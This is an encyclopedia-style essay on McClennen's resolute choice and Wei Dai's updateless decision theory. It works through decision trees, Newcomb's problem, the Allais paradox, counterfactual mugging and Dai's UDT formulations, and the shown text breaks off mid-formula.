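# Resolute choice and updateless decision theory

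## Plans, policies and choosing again along a decision tree

Resolute choice and updateless decision theory are two views about whether a rational person should follow a plan or policy that looked best beforehand when some other act looks better now. Suppose someone decides in January to save part of each month's pay for retirement. On payday, she would rather spend the money on one more treat and begin saving next month. She has learned nothing unexpected since January. Does the plan still give her a reason to save, or should she do what she now prefers?

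The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), which discusses a saver like her, attributes the reversal to the way people discount the future. A reward gains value as it gets closer, so a small reward available soon can be valued more than a larger one available later. If this happens every payday, she can reach old age with no savings, even though each choice suited her when she made it.

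The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent may rationally carry out a plan she adopted earlier even when she would now choose otherwise. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009 that an agent should follow the policy that would have been judged best before her evidence arrived, whether or not anybody ever adopted it. Most decision theorists accept neither view and hold that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The two views have a similar structure, but whether an argument for one also supports the other depends on why the earlier and later judgements disagree. Such disagreements can arise only in fairly special circumstances.

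### Trees and three kinds of chooser

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent will face and the chance events between them. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, follow the usual convention, in which a square node marks a choice, a circular node marks the arrival of information, and a plan is the part of the tree that remains when only one branch is kept at each square. A policy is a function from every possible observation to an act. It specifies the same choices as a complete plan, but as a mathematical object it exists whether or not anyone has resolved to follow it.

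Suppose the saver's employer offers a payroll scheme that deducts her contributions automatically, for a fee. Her tree then has two choice nodes and no chance nodes:

```
January
 ├── join the scheme ............ savings, less the fee     8
 └── stay out ── payday
                  ├── save ...... savings, no fee          10
                  └── spend ..... a treat, no savings       2
```

The numbers are her utilities in January, and they measure strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard way to fix them, which is to ask about gambles. The 8 means that in January she is indifferent between joining the scheme and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of saving without the fee (utility 10) and a 1/4 chance of not saving at all (utility 2). The gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, which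 is 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8. On payday, as before, she will rank spending above saving.

What she should do in January depends on what she assumes she will do on payday. A naive chooser treats every path through the tree as open to her, so she stays out of the scheme, intending to save, and then spends, which gives her 2 by her January utilities. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would spend if she stayed out, so she rules out the path that ends in saving on her own and joins the scheme for 8. A resolute chooser stays out and then saves, because that was the best plan at the start, and gets 10.

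Ulysses faces the same tree when he decides whether to have his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passes the sirens. If he is tied up, he gets home with some humiliation. He could in principle listen untied and sail on, but he knows that the song will make him want to stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice does not apply to him because the song changes his attitudes, and its defenders mostly need it for agents whose attitudes to risk depart from expected utility. Other philosophers apply resolute choice more widely. Michael Bratman, who works on intention and planning, thinks that a rational planner in the retirement case keeps to the plan, largely because she would otherwise regret it.

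People of each type seem to exist, though experimenters disagree about the proportions. The economist Hey and a co-author had subjects allocate money in two steps, with a random event in between. They classed most subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and few as naive. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, which draws on a different experiment, reports slightly more naive subjects than resolute ones and very few sophisticated ones. Neither result is evidence about which type is rational.

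### Newcomb's problem

Dai's proposal grew out of problems in which, unlike in the saver's tree, someone tries to forecast what the agent will do. The oldest of these is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

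| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory both tell the agent to maximize expected utility, and they differ over which probabilities go into the sum. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent performs the act:

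V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × u(act, state)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility. For an evidential decision theorist, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so with these payoffs for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

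A causal decision theorist objects that the choice is only a sign of what is in the box. The money is already there or it isn't, and nothing the agent does can change that, so its probability, *p*, should be the same in both sums. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. One-boxers do end up richer, but the causal reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports it, is that the problem rewards irrationality. A causal decision theorist can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition before the forecast and still maintain that one-boxing itself is a mistake.

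Judging whole policies in advance resolves this disagreement only if the judgment is made from early enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction depends on the agent's genes. A commitment made after birth has no causal influence on that prediction, so the best policy is still two-boxing by the causal standard and one-boxing by the evidential one. "Ex ante" means judged from before the agent has learned which branch of the tree it is on. One therefore also has to specify which earlier moment or state of information the policies are judged from, and whether they are compared causally or evidentially.

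### Why the best plan ordinarily stays best

When no predictor is involved, a simple result links plans to later choices. Resolute choice and updateless decision theory matter only where this result fails.

Let *e* stand for an observation the agent might make, *w* for a state of the world, and π for a policy, so that π(*e*) is the act it assigns to *e*. Before any observation, the value of the policy is the utility of each possible result weighted by its probability:

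V(π) = Σ P(*e*, *w*) × u(π(*e*), *w*), summed over every *e* and *w*

The probability of *e* and *w* together equals P(*e*) × P(*w* | *e*). Gathering the terms that share an observation gives

V(π) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(π(*e*) | *e*), summed over every *e*

where EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of act *a* computed with the probabilities P(*w* | *e*). Those are exactly the probabilities the agent will have after seeing *e*, provided that she conditionalizes, which means replacing her prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what she has learned.

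Each observation now has its own term, and the act planned for *e* appears only in the term for *e*. The total is therefore largest when each term is as large as possible, and maximizing the term for *e* is the same problem the agent will face if she observes *e*. Conversely, if the best plan assigned to some *e* an act that was worse, given *e*, than an available alternative, switching to the alternative would raise the plan's value by P(*e*) times the difference. Unless P(*e*) is zero, the plan would then not have been the best. So the best plan also prescribes the best act at every node the agent reaches with positive probability. The argument doesn't apply to nodes of probability zero, because a bad act there doesn't lower the plan's value.

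*Dealing with observations*, a chapter on optimization under uncertainty, proves both directions and works through a card game. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. A dealer gives one card to the gambler and keeps one. The gambler looks at her card and either folds, which pays $0, or challenges, which wins her $1 if her card is higher and loses her $1 if it is lower. A policy picks one of these two acts for each of the four cards, so there are 16 policies.

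One could evaluate all 16, but it is quicker to take the cards one at a time. A gambler who sees a 2 knows that the dealer holds 1, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/3, so challenging is worth (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

| Her card | Value of challenging | Value of folding | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | fold |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0 | fold |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | challenge |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | challenge |

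The policy in the last column has an expected value of 1/4 × (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1) = 1/3 of a dollar before the deal, and none of the other 15 does better. A plan that also challenged on a 2 would be worth 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of a dollar less. The gambler would regret that plan on seeing the 2, when the expected loss from challenging is 1/3 of a dollar. The loss before the deal is smaller only because it is weighted by the 1/4 chance of being dealt a 2.

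The same reasoning extends to longer trees when applied repeatedly, from the last choices back to the first. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) states the general result. If an agent maximizes expected utility, conditionalizes and keeps the same attitudes to risk, the course of action that is optimal at a node is also optimal from the standpoint of any earlier node. The converse holds wherever the later node has positive probability. Resoluteness therefore makes no difference to what such an agent does, and naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all play the card game the same way.

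### What the result depends on

The derivation used five conditions:

- The agent evaluates plans, and later acts, by expected utility.
- Her utility function does not change along the way.
- She conditionalizes on what she observes.
- The chances and payoffs on one branch do not depend on what she plans to do on another.
- She can alter the plan on one branch while leaving the rest as it was.

Without expected-utility evaluation, the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Siniscalchi gives the example of an urn with 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is green. If it is green, she receives 1 in any case. If not, she bets on amber or on blue for a prize of 1. She is cautious and judges every option by the lowest expected payoff that any mix of blue and green would allow. Before the draw, a plan to bet on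 blue wins if the ball is blue or green, so its chance is 2/3 whatever the mix. A plan to bet on amber could have a chance as low as 1/3, so she plans to bet on blue. Then she hears that the ball is not green. There might have been no blue balls at all, so the worst case for blue is now 0, while for amber it is 1/3, and she switches. Her tastes have not changed, and she has conditionalized every probability she took seriously. But blue was a safe bet only because she would also win on green, which made up for any shortage of blue balls, and the green branch is now gone. Galanis (2021) makes the general point that an agent with expected-utility preferences can both keep to her best plan and ignore branches that did not occur, while an agent whose preferences are sensitive to this kind of uncertainty must give up one or the other.

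The saver's problem is that her utility function changes. When she decides what to do on payday, she ranks her options differently than she did when she chose the plan in January.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that if an expected-utility maximizer assigns new probabilities after each event of positive probability, conditionalization is the only way to do so that always respects the earlier plan. But conditionalization has critics. Zendejas Medina (2023) observes in *Just as Planned* that two of its most influential defences seem to require that a rational agent is never uncertain what her evidence is, and many philosophers find that requirement too strong.

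In a variant of the card game, the payoff on one branch depends on the plan for another. The dealer accurately predicts whether the gambler would challenge on a 1 and, if she would, pays her an extra $3 on a 4. The policy of challenging on 1, 3 and 4 is now worth 1/4 × (−1 + 0 + 1/3 + 4) = 5/6 of a dollar, compared with 1/3 for the old policy. But a gambler who sees a 1 will certainly lose a dollar by challenging, and she cannot get the bonus, which is paid only on a 4. Her plan for the 1 affects two terms of the sum, and if she conditionalizes on seeing the 1, she counts only the loss.

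It is easy to overlook that a plan cannot always be changed on one branch alone. A bettor who divides a fixed budget among several outcomes can add to one bet only by taking from another. Once she knows the result, she will wish she had staked everything on the winner. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that it would be absurd to call her original allocation inconsistent for that reason, and they compare a plan only with alternatives that agree with it on every branch that did not occur.

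Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a stranger failure. A driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. Taking the first exit is disastrous and worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one, so any plan must treat them alike. If he cannot randomize, the best plan is to drive past both, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so turning off seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. The conflict remains if he can randomize. The best plan is then to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, for an expected 4/3, but at an exit, with the beliefs Piccione and Rubinstein find natural, he would prefer to drive on with probability 1/3. In both cases he wants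 to abandon his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

McClennen built resolute choice on cases where the agent either doesn't evaluate options by expected utility or has a utility function that changes. Predictor cases, including counterfactual mugging, the one updateless decision theorists discuss most, instead violate the requirement that the chances and payoffs on one branch not depend on what the agent plans to do on another.

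## McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen developed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), a book about whether a rational agent has to maximize expected utility. Expected utility theory rests on two principles, the ordering principle and the independence axiom. According to McClennen's *Introduction and sketch of the main argument* (1990), the ordering principle is that a rational agent can compare any two options and has transitive preferences (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z). It also requires that her ranking of two options not depend on the context in which she meets them, though theorists seldom state this requirement. The independence axiom is that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion should not change her preference.

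Many people violate the independence axiom in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Lotito gives the usual version in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. People typically take the certain million. The second choice is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, and people typically take the chance of $5 million. In both choices, the options differ only within an 11% slice of probability, where one option pays $1 million for certain and the other has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million. The remaining 89% pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Under the independence axiom, this shared part should not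 affect which option people prefer.

Several rules for evaluating gambles produce this pattern. A convenient one comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who proposed it long after McClennen's book. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, orders the possible utilities from worst to best, *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ *u*₃ and so on, and values a gamble at

*u*₁ + r(P(*u*₂ or better)) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + r(P(*u*₃ or better)) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

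The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least she can get. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probabilities, so the agent is cautious.

### An Allais tree

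Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and postpone the choice until after the chance event:

```
start
 ├── 0.89 ............................... 1
 └── 0.11 ── choice
              ├── sure thing ............ 1
              └── gamble
                   ├── 10/11 ............ 2
                   └── 1/11 ............. 0
```

At the start, the plan to take the sure thing is worth 1. The plan to gamble gives a 99% chance of at least 1 and a 10% chance of 2, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The agent therefore plans to take the sure thing. If she reaches the choice, the gamble on its own is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, while the sure thing is still worth 1, so she now prefers to gamble.

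Neither her utilities nor her attitude to risk has changed. Viewed from the start, planning to gamble lowers her chance of getting at least 1 from 100% to 99%. Under this rule, that reduces the plan's value by 0.0199, more than the 0.01 she gains from a 10% chance of an extra unit. Once she reaches the choice node, she no longer has the 89% chance of 1. If the 0.89 branch had paid 0 instead, the plan to gamble would have been worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and the plan to take the sure thing 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so she would have wanted to gamble from the start. An expected-utility maximizer with these utilities plans to gamble in either tree and then does so.

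A naive chooser plans to take the sure thing but gambles when she gets there. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will gamble but cannot prevent it in this tree, so she too faces a prospect she values at 0.9901. If someone offered, before the chance event, to hold her to the sure thing for a fee, she should accept any fee below 1 − 0.9901 = 0.0099. A resolute chooser plans to take the sure thing and does so without paying anyone to hold her to it.

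| Chooser | What she does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans on the sure thing, then gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, with nobody to bind her | expects to gamble, and does | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, with binding on offer for 0.005 | pays, and gets the sure thing | 0.995 |
| Resolute | takes the sure thing | 1 |

Buchak discusses a version by the philosopher Rachael Briggs in which the sophisticated chooser refuses a bonus. Adapted to this tree, it lets her either choose an option now or wait, learn which branch she is on and collect an extra 0.005. If she waits, she will gamble, so waiting is worth 0.9951. She therefore chooses the sure thing now, for 1, and turns down both the information and the money. A resolute chooser waits, collects the bonus and still takes the sure thing, for a total of 1.005.

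McClennen's own example, which Lotito works through, goes in the opposite direction. An agent prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She has a 34% chance of reaching a choice between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. She therefore plans to gamble on the $2,500, but if she reaches the choice, she will prefer the certain $2,400. At the start, she can instead take a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. A sophisticated chooser does so, because she expects that otherwise she would abandon her plan and have only a 34% chance of $2,400 and nothing else. A resolute chooser declines and carries out her plan to gamble, so resoluteness has no particular connection with caution.

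### Four principles

Lotito sets out the conditions that McClennen used to tell the three kinds of chooser apart:

- *Simple reduction*: when the agent makes a single choice at the start and chance does the rest, she ranks plans only by the outcomes they may lead to and the probabilities of those outcomes.
- *Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence*: she judges a plan in the same way whether one choice sets the whole of it going or she has to carry it out step by step.
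- *Dynamic consistency*: what she finds acceptable at a later node is whatever the plans she found acceptable at the start prescribe from there on.
- *Separability*: at any node, she chooses as she would if the problem had begun there, with no history and no other branches.

These conditions conflict in the Allais tree. If a machine were going to carry out whichever plan the agent picked, simple reduction implies that she should pick the plan of taking the sure thing. The coincidence condition implies that she should also favour that plan when she must carry it out herself, and dynamic consistency implies that she should then take the sure thing when she reaches the choice. But she would gamble if offered the same two options outside the tree, so separability implies that she should gamble within it too.

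Naive choosers violate dynamic consistency. Sophisticated choosers violate coincidence, because they would choose the best plan if a machine carried it out but reject it when they have to carry it out themselves. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps dynamic consistency, coincidence and simple reduction, and gives up separability.

McClennen calls the combination of simple reduction and coincidence plan reduction. Together with dynamic consistency and separability, it implies both the ordering principle and independence. To derive independence, suppose an agent prefers A to B when nothing else is at stake. By separability, she picks A over B at a node that she reaches with probability *p*. By dynamic consistency, the plan to pick A was the acceptable one at the start. By plan reduction, she must then prefer a gamble that gives A with probability *p*, and some third prize otherwise, to the same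 gamble with B in place of A. The economist Peter Hammond had argued along these lines that anyone who values acts only by their consequences must obey the ordering principle and independence. McClennen split Hammond's premise into separate conditions to see which ones a rational agent has to accept.

In *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), McClennen concludes that the theorems do not establish ordering and independence as requirements of rationality. He points out in *Conclusions* (1990) that someone who finds Allais's pattern reasonable can infer that one of the derivation's premises is false. But this inference alone doesn't favour resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser also avoids the derivation's conclusion, by giving up coincidence and with it plan reduction, so McClennen needed a further reason to reject separability.

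### The cost of separability

That reason is pragmatic. Defenders of the axioms often argue that people who violate them do worse than they could have done, for example by falling into money pumps, series of trades that leave them certain to lose. McClennen accepts this kind of test and applies it to separability. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a later chapter of McClennen's book, describes an entrepreneur who offers the sophisticated chooser protection against her own later choices for a modest fee. She accepts, although she would do better in every event by acting as her own agent for free. In the Allais tree, the bound sophisticated chooser has 0.995 in every event and the resolute chooser has 1. McClennen thinks that rationality should help people get what they want, and that it looks more like a liability if they have to pay for such protection. In *Rethinking rational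 cooperation*, McClennen says the standard theory leaves out a capacity to coordinate with one's future selves, guided by plans one has deliberately adopted.

I'd be wrong to call this a proof that resolute choosers always do better.

The fee shows only that a resolute chooser does better than a sophisticated one who pays to bind herself. A sophisticated chooser who gambles without binding herself ends up with 2 in one case out of ten, when the resolute chooser has 1. The resolute plan is better than the sophisticated chooser's only by the evaluation both made at the start, where its advantage is 0.0099. To get that advantage, the resolute chooser has to turn down a gamble that, taken alone, she would value at 0.65 more than the sure thing.

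A defender of separability can also deny that the resolute plan was ever available. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen states the objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so those who set out to be resolute end up behaving like naive choosers. If that is right, the bound chooser has passed up nothing, because a plan nobody can follow isn't a real alternative.

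Buchak traces the dispute to two views of what an agent is. On the first, a person is a series of time-slices, each of which decides for itself and can influence later ones only as it might influence other people, by changing their incentives or removing options. No time-slice can then choose the whole resolute plan, so sophisticated choice makes sense. On the second, the agent is the person extended over time, who can choose a strategy once and for all, and it would be odd for her to treat her own later acts as fixed facts while she deliberates. Buchak doesn't decide between these views, but thinks resolute choice may be the best option for those who believe a person's time-slices have a unity that separate people lack. Johan Gustafsson, by contrast, defends separability against McClennen.

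Even if one thinks in terms of separate selves, Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, observes that selves in the same mind cannot hide their intentions from one another, which rules out bluffing and betrayal. Jaffray still expects cooperation to fail sometimes, and proposes a procedure in which each later self vetoes any plan that would leave her worse off than her best available option by more than a fixed amount. In the Allais tree, the self at the choice node would veto the sure thing unless she was willing to give up about 0.65. Resoluteness then comes in degrees, and how resolute a person is is partly an empirical matter.

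McClennen puts less weight on such limits. In a 1997 paper on pragmatic rationality and rules, which Piper discusses in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen treats weakness of will as a sign of imperfect rationality. On that view, a person who can't carry out a sensible resolution is like one who can't follow a valid proof, and we can learn little from her failure about what rationality requires.

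### When tastes change

In *Connections*, another chapter of the 1990 book, McClennen links resolute choice to the work of the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz studied people whose tastes change predictably because, like the saver, they overvalue the near future.

In Hammond's example, which Lotito retells, a man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. Failing that, he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he starts and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he never starts, and if he is resolute, he starts and then stops. Resolute choice is risky because a man who overestimates his resolve becomes an addict, while the sophisticated chooser loses only the pleasure of a harmless trial.

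In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the philosopher Adrian Piper gives a case with payoffs for both selves. Irene wants to diet but knows that she will later want to give up, and she could have a dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Stick to the diet | Have her jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when she is tempted | 3 | 1 | 5 |

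By her earlier utilities, a naive Irene gets 1, a sophisticated Irene gets 4 by having her jaw wired, and a resolute Irene gets 5 by dieting unaided. The wiring corresponds to the fee. The later Irene also prefers dieting to having her jaw wired, and on Piper's account this is how McClennen explains why she should cooperate. If the later Irene had been sure to give in, the earlier Irene would have gone to the dentist. McClennen thus requires that the later self gain from the plan too. A sceptic will answer that when Irene is tempted, her jaw is not wired and the dentist is no longer a threat, so giving in still gets her 5 by her later utilities.

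McClennen's 1997 paper gives a more general reason for keeping to plans. According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen argues that coordination over time saves scarce resources, which the agent values both when she plans and when she acts. For instance, if the saver can rely on herself, she can spend the payroll scheme's fee on something else. That gives her later self some stake in being a reliable planner, though it may not outweigh the treat in front of her.

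Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, presents a dilemma for anyone who argues that resisting temptation serves the agent better. Thoma contends that the argument fails if success is measured by the agent's preferences over outcomes, as its proponents assume. If success is measured by something more basic, such as the desires behind those preferences, then her preferences during a craving may not reflect what she wants. Irene should then stick to her diet because it serves her desires better, and except in a special case she needs no theory of resoluteness to explain why. This objection has less force in the Allais tree, where no passing craving distorts the agent's preferences and the same attitude to risk favours different acts from different nodes.

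### Agreements with other people

McClennen had already applied resolute choice to the prisoner's dilemma in 1985. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 and mutual defection gives each of them 1. They could each pay 0.5 for an enforcement scheme that punishes defectors, and end up with 2.5. McClennen objects in *Rethinking rational cooperation* that, under the standard theory, rational people must settle for such second-best results, just as the sophisticated chooser must pay for binding. Thoroughly rational people who knew each other to be rational might cooperate without enforcement and keep the full 3.

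McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, traces the trouble to the view that rules are only maxims, to be set aside whenever another act looks better. David Gauthier had defended a position similar to McClennen's in *Morals by Agreement*. As McClennen explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), Gauthier held that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another act would bring more utility. Extending the argument from one person to two requires an extra assumption about the other player. A resolute dieter relies only on herself, but a resolute cooperator who misjudges the other player may end up with the worst result in the game.

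### Commitment or preference

A resolute chooser who takes the sure thing in the Allais tree might want to gamble but hold herself back, or she might want the sure thing. Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory, remarked in 2024 that McClennen's book is not always clear about which he means. Sometimes resoluteness seems to be an ability to make inner commitments, and sometimes a particular sensitivity to the rest of the tree. Kollin thinks a chooser could have one without the other.

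On the commitment reading, she still prefers the gamble at the node but overrides that preference because she resolved to. Lotito mostly describes her this way, as someone who intentionally makes a choice she disprefers. *Risk and Rationality* (2013) and Buchak's later reply to critics both link resolute choice to the view of a person as a single agent over time. The reply's definition also fits the commitment reading: resolute choice is picking a strategy and sticking to it. It cites Gauthier's 1997 article on the subject as well as McClennen. The strategy may come from the agent's earliest preferences or from a compromise among her time-slices. In the Allais tree, a compromise could even favour the gamble, since the later self has much more to gain from it than the earlier self has to lose.

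According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen both hold that a rational agent follows the deliberative procedure that best serves her concerns, even when it leads her to an act that doesn't serve them best. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. He will pay her in the morning if she has the intention, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Someone who always picks the best act available at the time knows that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention and doesn't get the million. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who was right to adopt the plan to drink should carry it out, which many philosophers find absurd.

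On the preference reading, the resolute agent has no contrary preference to override. The economist Mark Machina worked out this version in 1989. Machina's agent treats a risk she has run as something she has consumed, which still affects how she values what is left. At the choice node in the Allais tree, she therefore keeps the 0.89 chance of 1 in her calculation, although she knows it did not come up. She compares 1 with 0.9901, as she did at the start, and prefers the sure thing. Lotito regards Machina's model and McClennen's as substantially equivalent, and in this tree both agents do act alike. McClennen's wording can support either reading. The resolute agent is to treat her first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future", which suggests that how she evaluates changes. But Jaffray quotes McClennen describing a "cooperative arrangement" between present and future selves,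 which suggests that their preferences still differ.

The objection that people can't carry out their resolutions threatens only the commitment reading, because Machina's agent never has to act against her preference. But Machina's account doesn't help Irene, whose preferences change for reasons unrelated to risk. For her, the preference reading would need something closer to Michael Bratman's recent suggestion that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan, the agent may be under rational pressure to change her present preference to agree with the plan.

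The readings also give different answers when nobody made a plan. Suppose an agent learns about the Allais tree only after the chance event has brought her to the choice. She has no resolution to keep, so on the commitment reading, as it stands, she has no reason not to gamble. Machina's agent, told that she had run the same risk, would still take the sure thing.

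## Choosing a policy without updating on evidence

Updateless decision theory applies even to an agent who never made a plan. She works out which policy would have looked best before she had any evidence, then takes the action that policy assigns to what she has observed.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, an honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads, when the predictor asks her for the money.

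| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $1,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who conditionalizes on heads refuses, whether she is a causal or an evidential decision theorist. She has no chance of getting the $1,000, so paying would only lose her $100. An updateless agent accepts this but pays anyway, because the paying policy has an expected value of $450 by the probabilities before the toss. This is stranger than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since the one-boxer expects to find a million dollars, while the agent in the mugging knows she will get nothing.

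The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it is right with probability *q* for both payers and refusers. Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000*q*. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 1,000(1 − *q*), because the predictor sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is the better policy whenever *q* is above 0.55.

### The rule

Let *w* be a possible world, which settles everything that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, such as how the coin lands and whether the predictor makes a mistake. The value of a policy π is

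V(π) = Σ P(*w*) × u(π, *w*), summed over every *w*

where P(*w*) is the prior probability of *w* and u(π, *w*) is the utility of how things turn out in *w* if the agent follows π. She finds the policy π* with the highest value. When she observes *e*, she does π*(*e*).

This is the sum from the card game, except that the utility in a world can now depend on all of π, not only on π(*e*). As in the variant where the dealer pays a bonus, an agent who considers only the worlds where she observes *e* can miss part of the value of her choice of π(*e*).

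In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to a 1994 article in which Gauthier, McClennen's ally, argued for choosing among whole policies. They also mention a similar theory that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) arrives at the rule in a different way, by asking the reader to imagine being an artificial intelligence (AI) with access to its own source code, S. The AI receives an input X, a string that contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. Dai treats the world as another program that runs S as a subroutine at certain points. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the world that runs S on X will receive Y. The AI should therefore choose the output that makes the world-program run in the way the AI most prefers.

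In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, the world-program runs S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the output is to pay. If the coin lands tails, the program runs the predictor, which forecasts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that S would pay. An agent that receives the input "heads" looks through the program for everything that depends on its output. It finds the payment in one branch and the forecast in the other, counts both without setting the probability of tails to zero, and pays.

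Worlds that never run S on X, and don't otherwise depend on its output, add the same amount to the value of every option. The agent can ignore them, and in ordinary problems this has the same effect as conditionalizing. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the next ball will be red and earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. To get the best average score, the agent should announce the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent who conditionalizes would announce the same numbers. What the agent announces after two red balls affects its score only in the worlds where the first two balls are red, so it can ignore the other worlds when choosing that announcement.

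Dai's probabilities are part of a description of what the agent wants. They are the weights it gives to what happens in each program, and one can read them as how much it cares about different worlds. On that reading, an agent that pays $100 on heads gets something it values, a reward on tails. Someone who thinks the tails world doesn't exist will think the agent gets nothing for its $100.

### From single outputs to whole policies

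McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates Dai's theory in a more formal way. Let *E* be a complete history of how all the world-programs run, and U(*E*) its utility. The agent also needs what Dai calls a mathematical intuition, M, which supplies the probability that *E* will occur if the agent responds in a given way. Dai did not explain how M works and treated it as an open problem. In the original version, which Dai now calls UDT 1, an agent that receives X gives each output Y the value

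EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, *E*) × U(*E*), summed over every *E*

and returns the output with the highest value. It doesn't update on X, but it still considers only what to do on X.

In February 2010 Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of the same program receive the labels 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. They get $10 each if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copy with label 1 tries to work out what would happen if it answered A. That depends on what the program answers on label 2, which the other copy is trying to work out in the same way. One could build into M the assumption that the answers will differ, but only by solving the problem first.

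Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first and compare complete input-output maps. A map *f* has the value

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*), summed over every *E*

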